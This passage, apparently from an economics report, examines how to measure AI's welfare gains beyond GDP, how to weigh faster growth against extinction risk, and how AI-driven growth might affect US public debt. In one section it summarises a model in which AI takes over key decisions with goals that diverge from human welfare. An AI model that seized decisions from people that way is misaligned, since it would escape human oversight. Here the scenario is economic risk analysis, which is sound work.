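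The fall need not last, since patients and taxpayers will usually spend what they save on something else. Official statistics also include more than GDP. Coyle and Poquiz recommend tracking how people spend their time, which tasks they do at work and how much electricity the country generates. Poor price indexes could hide large improvements in medicine or law for years, but people would still notice if robots were building more robots and most people had stopped working.

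### Paying people to give up free services

Consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it, measures benefit more directly than spending does. For a free service, it is the whole value. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) estimates consumer surplus by offering people money to go without a good or service.

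The *GDP-B* paper applies this to Facebook. The researchers offered 2,885 American users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for a month. Each person saw one price and answered yes or no. To give the choices real consequences, the researchers carried out one in every 200 and checked online that those people stayed away. They estimated that half of users would have accepted $42.17, with a margin of error from about $33 to $54.

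GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) adds such values to GDP. At $42.17 a month, Facebook was worth $506 a year to the typical user, or $102 billion to its 202 million American users in 2017. Spread over the years since 2003, that adds 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. A second method gives 0.11 points, but it requires a reservation price for Facebook in 2003, which is very hard to estimate. The estimated welfare gain is $231 billion when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out the $1 and $1,000 offers, but more than $1 trillion when they include them. They estimate that better smartphones add more to growth, 0.63 points a year, but the valuations come from a university laboratory in the Netherlands.

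Some of the same researchers have now surveyed Americans about AI. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. Multiplying the average value per user by the number of users and by twelve gives the yearly consumer surplus. The table also includes an earlier estimate from Collis and the latest one from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the series.

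| | US users | Average value per month | Median value per month | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82 million | $98 | $0.52 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 99 million | $98 | $3.39 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115 million | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | over 120 million | slightly below March | – | $183 billion |

(The 2024 median comes from a separate pilot with 502 people. The paper's text also gives the July 2025 median as $2.27.)

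The surplus rose by 58% in the year to July 2026. Since March, all of the growth has come from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly. By comparison, the paper estimates that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, and it concludes that users, rather than AI companies, receive most of the benefit.

That conclusion depends on using the average. The surplus in March 2026 would be only $16 billion if calculated from the median, as in the Facebook study, which is about the same as the companies' revenue. The average is the right figure for a national total, but it is largely determined by a minority who say they would refuse hundreds of dollars. Their answers are also the hardest to trust, because this time nobody had to give anything up. The estimate is also biased downward, because about 12% of users refused even $500 and the calculation assumes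 AI is worth no more than that to any of them.

The survey question also asks about one person giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might demand $200 to give it up because her classmates would get ahead of her, but she might lose much less if the whole class stopped using it. Almost half of the users also use AI at work, so part of what they value may be output or pay that GDP already includes. On the other hand, respondents may forget the AI built into search engines and other products.

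Taken at face value, the extra surplus in the year to July 2026 was $67 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP. Adding it to official growth would raise the rate from 2.3% to 2.5%. That is at least double the yearly effect of Facebook, but the unmeasured gain from consumer chatbots is clearly too small to be the kind of boom the growth models describe.

Data on what people do at home point to larger gains per household. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) follow the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Because ChatGPT adopters may differ from other people, the researchers predict adoption from the sites each household visited before ChatGPT existed. Adoption led to much more leisure browsing and no change in time spent on useful tasks such as job searches and coursework. From this, they infer that ChatGPT made the useful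 tasks 76% to 176% more efficient, a gain that would not enter GDP.

The efficiency figures come from a model of how people divide their time, not from measurements of what they got done. The data also cover only home computers. Time on useful tasks didn't fall, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something the data don't cover, perhaps television or time on a phone. The finding that people mostly use ChatGPT for useful tasks at home is more secure than the estimated size of the efficiency gain.

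### Adding health, leisure and inequality

Consumer surplus still leaves out most of what makes a life go well. The best-known broader measure in economics comes from Charles Jones and Peter Klenow. It combines four things in one formula:

welfare = e × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − ½s²)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, and s measures consumption inequality. The constant ū sets the value of being alive relative to that of consuming more. To compare the United States with another country, Jones and Klenow imagine someone who doesn't know which person she would be in either. They calculate how much US consumption would have to change to make her indifferent between a life in each country.

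In France, for example, income per person in the mid-2000s was about two-thirds of the American level, but welfare was about nine-tenths, because French people live longer, work less and consume more equally. In most developing countries, welfare is further below the American level than income is, and shorter lives alone reduce welfare by 15% to 50%. Welfare also grew faster than income between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, by an average of 3.1% a year in the countries studied, compared with 2.1% for income.

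AI could make such a measure diverge widely from GDP. Suppose the bracket in the formula equals 5, so that living 1% longer is worth as much as consuming about 5% more. If AI-designed medicines raised life expectancy from 80 to 88 and changed nothing else, people would gain as much as if their consumption had risen by 65%. GDP might barely move, particularly if the medicines were cheap. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimates that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to present and future Americans. GDP would include only what patients paid for the cure, minus what they no longer spent on chemotherapy. Shorter working hours with no loss of consumption would also raise welfare without changing output.

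The opposite could happen if output soared while wages collapsed. When consumption is lognormally distributed, as it roughly is in real countries, log c − ½s² is the logarithm of median consumption. If average consumption tripled but the median stayed the same, the measure would not rise. If the median halved, measured welfare would fall as much as if everyone's consumption had halved, even in an economy several times larger.

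However, the formula handles the loss of work badly because it treats time without a job as leisure. Mass unemployment would therefore count as a benefit that partly offset the lost pay. That is reasonable for someone who has been longing to retire, but it counts a loss as a gain for someone who loved her work or relied on it for company and standing. Economists could correct this by valuing chosen and unchosen free time differently, but they would first need evidence on how people live when a whole society has little paid work. Studies of today's unemployed don't provide that evidence, because most people around them still have jobs.

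A newer approach avoids listing the ingredients of a good life. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, start from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If workers accept $1,000 less pay for a job with a one-in-10,000 lower chance of dying, they put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. That figure reflects everything a person expects to enjoy, including new products, clean air and freedom. It also depends on how much a dollar is worth to her, and interest rates show how fast that is changing. This gives

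growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − interest rate

From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States rose by 6.0% a year in current dollars. With a rate of time preference (ρ) of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, this implies that lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Applying a standard utility function to consumption growth gives only a doubling. Estimating utility from the value of a statistical life requires no price index, so it avoids the problem of new goods.

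An error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes the result by one percentage point a year. Trammell and Jones add one point to the rate on short-term government debt. If they should have added four, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940, which is hard to believe. Even their baseline estimate is that it has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980, a period in which Americans gained several years of life expectancy. AI would make it even harder to choose the right rate, because the safe rate and the return on capital differ by 20 points in some of the models described earlier.

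### Values inside the measures

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (August 2026), Keyun Ruan of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program proposes replacing economists' theory of value instead of repairing GDP. Ruan argues that economists developed their ideas of value for a world in which skilled work was scarce. Once machines can do most of that work, wages no longer reflect what a society can produce, and prices are a poor measure of benefit because a very valuable service may be free. Output could also keep growing while health, trust and people's control over their own lives got worse.

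Ruan also warns that AI systems may create the wants they satisfy, which directly challenges choice experiments. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot for company might refuse $500 to give it up for a month, and a choice experiment would count that as a large benefit.

Ruan would judge a technology or policy by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The theory gives weight to how the gains are distributed and to environmental limits. It also sets minimum levels for some goods, and no amount of another good can make up for falling below them. For example, a government could not justify taking away people's control over their lives by making them richer. Work matters for more than its pay because it also gives people structure, skills, social contact and bargaining power, and Ruan wants governments to ask what will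 replace each of these.

Ruan's theory covers what the Jones and Klenow formula leaves out, but it doesn't yet measure anything. Ruan deliberately offers no equation and says that formal versions should come after the moral choices. Until someone makes those choices, two officials could apply the theory to the same policy and reach opposite conclusions. Some of the things it counts as valuable, such as the "collective expansion of consciousness", are also much more disputable than health or income.

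The usual objection to all such measures is that they present somebody's moral opinions as statistics. Population is a clear case, because no economic data could show whether additional lives should count as a benefit in themselves. Most economists measure growth per person, so a country that doubles its population at the same living standard shows no growth. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) does count additional lives as a benefit, and each 1% rise in population then adds as much to welfare as a rise of almost 3% in consumption per person. A country with 2% growth in consumption per person and 1% growth in population has welfare growth of 2% by the first method and about 5% by the second.

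Jones and Klenow make similar choices when they set the value of being alive and use a logarithm for consumption, which fixes the curvature of utility at 1. GDP also reflects value judgments. It gives a dollar the same weight whoever spends it, and gives no weight to an extra year of life or a parent's unpaid care. Those choices did little harm while output, health and wages mostly rose together. If AI causes them to diverge, a government could publish the middle household's consumption, life expectancy and hours of chosen leisure side by side and let citizens decide how to weight them. The government would still need its own weights to decide whether eight more years of life make up for the loss of most paid work.

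## Ethical arguments: does growth outweigh other concerns?

Welfare measures can show how much better off growth would make people, but not how much a society should risk or give up to get it. Some economists and technologists think growth should come before nearly every other policy aim. Fast growth from AI could strengthen their case by bringing larger gains sooner, but this depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer and on how the growth affects the risk of extinction.

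### The case for putting growth first

In 1988 the economist Robert Lucas compared India, where incomes were doubling about every 50 years, with South Korea, where they were doubling every ten. He wrote that the consequences for human welfare were so large that once one starts to think about them, "it is hard to think about anything else".

In 2003 Lucas compared the benefits of growth with those of smoothing out booms and recessions, which took up much of economists' attention. He calculated that removing all fluctuations in US consumption since the Second World War would be worth about 0.05% of consumption, or $20 a year to someone who spends $40,000. Even the Dallas Fed's modest AI scenario, which leaves the economy 3% richer, is eventually worth 60 times as much. With γ at 1 and ρ at 3%, a permanent extra percentage point of growth is worth nearly 800 times as much. Lucas's figure is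 an average, but recessions mostly hurt the people who lose their jobs. Some economists who allowed for this put the cost of recessions at several per cent of consumption, which is similar to the gain in the Dallas Fed's scenario but smaller than the gain from a permanent extra point of growth.

The economist Tyler Cowen turned this kind of comparison into a moral theory in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), which he summarises in an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Most policies help some people and hurt others, and philosophers disagree about how to add up the results. Cowen argues that adding up is easy when the differences in wealth are large. Almost everyone would be better off in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, or in Denmark today than in Denmark in 1930. If much greater wealth is clearly better, so are the choices that lead to it, and small differences in growth compound into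 large differences in wealth. If the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living.

Cowen adds that future wellbeing matters as much as present wellbeing, so a small sacrifice now is easily justified if it makes every later generation richer. He defines wealth broadly to include leisure and a healthy environment. He also wants growth to be sustainable, which rules out a boom that ends in collapse. In his view, absolute human rights limit what a government may do to pursue growth.

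Advocates of fast AI development go further and argue that delay kills people. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the argument more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, many from ageing and diseases that very advanced AI might cure. He argues that never building such AI isn't safe, because everyone now alive will die anyway.

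### What a much higher income is worth

If consumption grows by 10% a year for 25 years instead of 2%, people end up 6.6 times richer, or 7.4 times if growth compounds continuously, as it does in most of the models below. To compare that gain with other things people value, it helps to know how much they would pay to stay alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. The table starts from that ratio and shows how the value of a year of life rises with income.

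| Consumption | Worth of a year of life, γ = 1 | Worth of a year of life, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| After 25 years of 2% growth | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| After 25 years of 10% growth | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| After 25 years of 30% growth | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 7.0 |

If γ is 1, a year of life after the 10% boom is 29% better than a year after ordinary growth. If γ is 2, it is only 8% better, and even unlimited consumption would improve it by less than 10%. An 8% gain is still large, but lengthening lives from 80 years to about 86 would be worth as much. For someone who accepts γ = 2, the boom is comparable to a very successful health programme and doesn't outweigh everything else.

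Cowen's refusal to discount the future widens the gap between the two cases. Suppose growth returns to 2% after the boom. With γ at 1, every later year is better by the same amount, so the total gain has no limit. With γ at 2, the yearly gain shrinks towards zero, because people in the slower economy eventually become rich enough that the difference hardly matters. The total undiscounted gain is then worth about as much to each person as six years of life at today's standard.

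Happiness surveys support something close to γ = 1, at least over the incomes people have today. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet average happiness had not risen as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, in which case growth that raises everyone's income adds little happiness. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin's finding in 2008 with data from many countries. They found that average life satisfaction across countries rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income, with no sign of an income above which it stopped rising.

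Researchers have also disagreed about whether day-to-day feelings keep improving as income rises. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that they stopped improving above a household income of about $75,000, although people's overall ratings of their lives kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in 2021. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed the data together and concluded in 2023 that happiness levels off at around $100,000 only for the unhappiest fifth of people. For most others, it continues to rise with each doubling of income.

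None of these studies provides evidence about incomes ten or a hundred times higher than today's. Survey scales also have a maximum. If each doubling of income adds half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, people who now answer 7 would reach 10 after six doublings, but 30% annual growth for 25 years would bring more than nine. Either the relationship would have to change or the scale would stop registering improvements. Cowen himself says that past a certain level of comfort a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth. His stronger reasons are pluralist ones, such as the creativity, discovery and tolerance he thinks richer societies produce.

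### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, an AI system raises consumption by 10% for every year of use but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the society should keep using the AI. As people get richer, though, their lives become worth more relative to extra consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

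With γ at 1, the ratio rises so slowly that they should keep going for 40 years, by which point consumption would be 55 times higher and the cumulative chance of extinction would be one in three. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start and they should never begin, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones made up both yearly risk figures for illustration. Nobody can measure the risk accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%, but with γ at 1, that difference determines whether they should use AI for 40 years or not at all.

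Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. A society can either adopt AI and face an immediate chance of extinction, or refuse it and keep growing by 2% a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
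|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ = 1, a gamble for infinite consumption is worth taking however small the chance of survival. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that γ = 1 at extreme incomes, whatever surveys find at ordinary incomes. If γ = 2, even infinite consumption isn't worth a 10% chance of extinction.

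Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk far more than faster growth does. With γ at 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises it by about two percentage points, whereas halving mortality raises it by 24. As Jones explains, an extra year of life and a lower chance of extinction are "in the same units", so the value of extra years doesn't diminish as the value of extra consumption does. A society that accepted a 29% risk on these figures would do so almost entirely for the medical benefits. If researchers could get most of those benefits from narrower and safer AI, the case for taking that risk would largely disappear.

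*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, extends the analysis to different ways AI could go wrong. Their scenarios branch at four points: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions from people, whether its goals then match human welfare, and whether it can correct those goals as circumstances change. They assume that only a takeover brings explosive growth, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow the economy down. If both outcomes at each branch are equally likely, the chance of doom is 19%. One danger they describe is an AI that pursues too narrow a goal and neglects something people need, such as fresh water. Other dangers appear only later, when growth has side effects that the AI's goals don't account for, or when the AI stops working and people can no longer run the world without it.

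In the main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, ρ is 3% and γ is 1.5. A planner acting for humanity should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% in exchange for this growth. If extinction is certain but comes later, the growth is worth having only if people survive for at least 196 years first. With γ at 1, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45%. Even then, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

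The 0.28% figure is far below anything in Jones's table, and γ explains only part of the difference. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be barely worth living. With γ at 1.5, this means today's wellbeing is more than 99% of its possible maximum, so growth can add almost nothing. It also means a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an average American, instead of Jones's $250,000. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. Both papers' results are sensitive to γ, but the very low tolerance for risk in the main case depends on an extreme value of life.

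### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

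(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%, so the 97% figure depends on a near-complete cure for ageing.

The formula also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than certain death for 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Few people would accept the second option. Some think extinction is worse because it also ends every family and culture. Jones notes that people who think this would accept less risk than his own model allows, since his model also treats the two cases as equivalent.

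In Bostrom's model, when waiting makes AI safer, the best choice is often to delay, usually for less than ten years. Waiting is least worthwhile when safety research advances very quickly, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting then achieves little. In many cases the best course is to develop the capability fast and then pause briefly before full deployment.

In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) firmly favored safety over speed. He estimates that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

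The two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. By a rough calculation, a year's delay means about 62 million deaths, or 0.75% of the people now alive, if AI would have prevented them all. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would therefore justify about 16 months of delay if only existing people count, compared with 10 million years if all possible future people do. Cowen counts future people fully, so his premise supports the 2003 conclusion better than it supports a race to deploy AI. Bostrom acknowledges that his newer paper leaves out future generations.

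At sixteen months of delay per percentage point of risk, delaying AI is still worthwhile if safety research makes progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path up to a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the lab can repeat the path with a smaller share of its machines and use the rest for more safety work. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 75% is a judgement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. But if the benefit were even a tenth of that in Gan's scenario, a year's delay would save more existing people than would die because of it. If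 safety research achieved almost nothing, people would die because of the delay for no benefit.

### Could faster growth be safer?

Jones treats growth and survival as competing goals, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that they often aren't, because standing still can also be dangerous. A world with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses faces some risk every year, even if nobody invents anything new. If it stays at that level of technology forever, catastrophe is eventually certain. Survival requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero, and faster progress shortens the dangerous period before it does.

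In the model, the risk might fall because people give up a growing share of consumption for safety as they become richer. An extra dollar matters less to them, and staying alive matters more. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the income. The yearly risk therefore first rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar theory about income and pollution. The risk falls fast enough for long-term survival only if γ is above 1, and this same curvature limits the direct benefit of growth.

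In the simulation, γ is 1.5, the yearly risk today is 0.1%, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap that brings forward ten years of technological progress raises this chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If the leap itself carried more than about a 1.1% chance of extinction, it would lower the overall chance of survival.

Growth can carry such a risk if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each new invention brings a fixed chance of disaster, making the same inventions sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping would reduce it. If many inventions at once are more dangerous than the same ones in sequence, speed may raise the total risk, although good policy can offset this. Advanced AI probably involves both kinds of danger, and nobody knows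 the proportions. In Gan's model, which includes both, slowing down adds months of exposure to existing systems and makes the next step safer only if researchers use the time well.

The newsletter post *AI acceleration* uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to argue that faster AI is the solution to AI risk. The paper supports this only under conditions that may not hold. Its main result concerns faster progress across all technologies, including protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that speeding up only dangerous technologies can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. They also assume that governments respond sensibly, and they say the result is not an argument against regulating risky technology. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic objects that fear of a rival can lead countries to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they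 are. Even when countries and companies can afford safety, each may still prefer that others pay for it.

A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), reaches the more limited conclusion that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which they face the choice Jones describes between growth and safety. The result rules out stagnation as a safe option, but it doesn't show whether growth of 10% or 30% from AI would be above or below the safest rate.

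### Who gains, who consents and where growth leads

Cowen's argument assumes that nearly everyone is better off in a much richer society. That has mostly been true when growth raised wages, but growth from AI might not raise them. The economists surveyed last winter expected the typical household's income to grow far more slowly than the economy if AI progress is rapid. Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College, who replied to Cowen in Cato Unbound, accepts that growth compounds but asks why he should make his grandchildren richer still when they will be much richer than he is anyway. He would trade some growth for better community colleges and a higher minimum wage now.

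Faster growth makes Kim's question harder to dismiss. After 25 years of growth at 10%, an extra dollar is worth 11 times less to a typical person than today if γ is 1, and 117 times less if γ is 2. Cowen replies that growth has reduced poverty more than redistribution has, and he supports transfers that raise growth, such as programmes against malnutrition. This is a good answer where poor people share in the growth, but it fails if the gains go to a few owners and nobody redistributes them.

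Poorer people also have more reason to accept AI's risks in exchange for growth. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American, but only 2.5 years of her own consumption to someone who consumes half as much. She would use the AI even at a 2% yearly risk of extinction, a risk the average American would refuse. Her choice makes sense only if her own consumption grows, and she faces the risk whether or not it does.

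Some critics object that money can't buy much of what makes life good. Cowen's broad definition of wealth is meant to answer them, but the more good things it includes, the less his theory helps to judge policies that raise GDP and reduce something else, such as leisure or clean air. A review published by the Cato Institute expresses doubt that people could agree on what belongs in this broader wealth. Someone who ranks community above income and someone who does the reverse could both claim to be maximising it.

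Rights conflict more directly with growth in the case of AI. Cowen treats them as absolute limits on the pursuit of growth but deliberately doesn't say what they are. If people have a right not to face a serious risk of death without their consent, a company that takes a 5% chance of causing human extinction violates it, however rich people become if they survive. Defenders of growth can reply that every society imposes some risks on its members, such as those from traffic and power stations, and that a ban on AI would condemn some sick people to death without their consent. But those ordinary risks are far smaller, and governments regulate them. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decision about AI may rest with a few executives and political leaders who seem unusually willing to take risks.

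Finally, speeding up growth is different from changing its direction. A policy that brings a cure forward by ten years benefits people for those ten years, after which the world is much as it would have been, whereas a policy that prevents extinction or a permanent dictatorship affects every later year. Research policy can also change which technologies come first without slowing science overall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that a few years' head start for protective technologies could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Defenders of growth answer that nobody can steer the distant future reliably. But Cowen himself advises building good institutions, which should help in many possible futures, and doing so influences the direction of growth as well as its speed.

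### The premises the claim needs

Econlib, an economics website, summarizes Cowen's argument in three premises: wealth, broadly defined, makes people happier; future wellbeing counts as much as present wellbeing; and a mostly utilitarian ethics with some basic rights is correct. Together, these premises make growth the most important aim of public policy. The claim that growth from AI outweighs other concerns also requires that the growth last long enough to compound, that most people share in it, that extra income stay valuable at levels far above today's, and that speed not add much to the risk of catastrophe.

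The most disputed premises concern the lasting value of extra income and the effect of speed on risk, and assumptions that strengthen the case for growth on one weaken it on the other. With γ at 1 or below, extra income stays valuable forever, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model even a well-governed society never becomes safe enough to survive indefinitely. With γ above 1, growth can lead to lasting safety, but its direct benefits run out, and giving full weight to future people then favours caution over speed. Longer lives avoid this problem, so the best case for fast AI development rests more on medicine than on income.

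Someone could accept all of these premises and still not think that the next dollar or hour of effort should go to speeding up AI. Technology companies already invest enormous sums in AI, so extra public support might add little. Cowen concedes that economists know much better which policies damage growth than which raise it. Far less money and effort go into safety. Growiec and Prettner estimate that even someone who puts the chance of each main failure at 1% should be willing to spend at least 10% of consumption a year to remove it.

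## Budget calculations: public debt, taxes and the division of income

Most rich countries owe more than a year's output, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, and ageing populations are pushing that debt higher. Faster growth would make the debt easier to carry, unless interest rates rose as well. AI may also shift income from workers to the owners of machines, which could change whose income governments can tax, because much of their revenue comes from wages. In the rest of this section, "growth" means growth in total output after inflation.

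### The debt equation

Economists measure public debt as a ratio to the economy's yearly output. From one year to the next, the ratio changes by roughly

change in debt ratio = (r − g) × debt ratio − primary balance

Here r is the average real interest rate on the debt, and the primary balance is revenue minus all spending other than interest. If a government borrows only to pay interest, its debt grows at the rate r while output grows at the rate g. The ratio of debt to output then rises when r is above g and falls when r is below g.

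The United States also borrows for other spending. CBO's *Testimony About the Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the primary deficit at 2.6% of GDP in 2026 and the debt at about 101%. The table rounds the debt to 100%, keeps the primary deficit at 2.6% and starts with r and g both at 2%. A boom then raises g to 4%.

| | r | Change in the first year, if all debt pays the new rate | Debt after ten years, if all debt pays the new rate | Debt after ten years, if refinancing takes six years |
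|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boom | 2% | +2.6 points | 126% | 126% |
| Boom, r unchanged | 2% | +0.6 points | 105% | 105% |
| Boom, r rises equally | 4% | +2.6 points | 126% | 121% |
| Boom, r rises twice as much | 6% | +4.6 points | 150% | 138% |

In the standard formula for interest rates, r rises as much as g if γ is 1 and twice as much if γ is 2. Apart from the gain on old bonds, extra growth therefore does not ease the debt burden in the first case and makes it worse in the second. In past data, however, Chow and colleagues found that r rose by only about half a point for each point of expected growth, which would put the yearly increase in debt at 1.6 points.

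The last column is lower because a bond sold at 2% keeps paying 2% until it matures, even if rates rise. Bales assumes that the US government takes about six years to refinance its debt at current rates. During those years output and tax revenue grow faster while much of the interest bill stays fixed, so the government gains at bondholders' expense. This gain depends on the boom surprising investors, who would otherwise have demanded a higher rate from the start. It is also small for governments that borrow for only a few months at a time.

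### Half a point of extra growth

Growth also changes the primary balance, which the table holds fixed. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, estimates this effect using CBO's "rules of thumb" for how the budget responds to small changes in the economy. If annual productivity growth were half a percentage point higher, US debt would be near 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

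Revenue grows slightly faster than output because people move into higher tax brackets when their pay rises faster than prices. Spending grows more slowly. The cost of Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health programmes, depends largely on the number of old people, and Congress sets much of the rest each year without a formula tying it to growth. A Social Security pension reflects the retiree's past wages when it begins, but afterwards it rises only with prices. When output is 1% higher, Social Security spending is therefore only about 0.25% higher in the first decade, rising to 0.81% after thirty years, when most pensioners have pensions based on the higher wages.

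The post gives two values, 1.07 and 1.53, for the elasticity of revenue, which is the percentage by which revenue rises when output rises by 1%. Official estimates support the lower one. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites a CBO projection that half a point of extra productivity growth would raise revenue as a share of GDP by only 0.14 percentage points after thirty years. Output would by then be about 16% higher, which implies an elasticity of about 1.05. An elasticity of 1.53 would raise the revenue share by about 1.5 points. Bales uses 1.53 in simulations where 0.4 points of growth from AI lowers debt in 2056 from 185% of GDP to 139%, so those simulations probably overstate the fall in debt.

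The main conclusion also holds with the lower elasticity. Dynan and colleagues find that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth would leave debt 39 points lower after thirty years, at about 136% of GDP instead of 175%. Slow-growing spending accounts for 30 points and higher revenue for only 2. The other 7 come from existing debt, because a larger economy reduces it as a share of GDP by more than higher interest rates increase it. If interest rates didn't rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

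Lustig, Kung and Paron use the same reasoning to explain why bond yields fell around AI releases. By their estimate, an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 70 basis points. In their data, ten-year yields fell by about 9 basis points in the fifteen days around a release, so investors would have had to raise their growth forecasts by only about a hundredth of a point each time. This is more plausible than the large changes in beliefs that the standard formula implied. But the debt's whole market value of $32 trillion depends on budget surpluses after 2055, because the surpluses that CBO's projections imply for the next thirty years are worth minus $12.5 trillion. They set the size of the later surpluses to match today's price.

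### Would Congress keep the gains?

The savings in these projections come largely from letting public spending grow more slowly than private incomes. Pensioners would become poorer relative to workers, and defence, roads and schools would take a smaller share of the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would allow this. For six decades, revenue and most spending outside pensions and health care have shown no trend relative to GDP. If Congress kept revenue and all non-interest spending in line with output, only about 7 of the 39 points would remain.

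Windfalls also tempt governments to cut taxes. In 2001 CBO projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion. Tax cuts, two wars, a financial crisis and a pandemic used them up. Lustig, Kung and Paron note that voters press for tax cuts when growth brings in extra revenue, but hardly anyone presses for tax increases when growth disappoints. If that pattern continues, good surprises will reduce the debt by less than bad surprises add to it.

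AI could bring costs that earlier booms did not. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. If AI caused the rise, other effects could offset more than half of that gain. Displaced workers would need income support, income would shift towards lightly taxed capital, and an arms race could raise defence spending. Medical benefits make the best ethical case for fast AI development, but by lengthening lives they would raise the cost of pensions and health care, straining the budget unless people also retired later.

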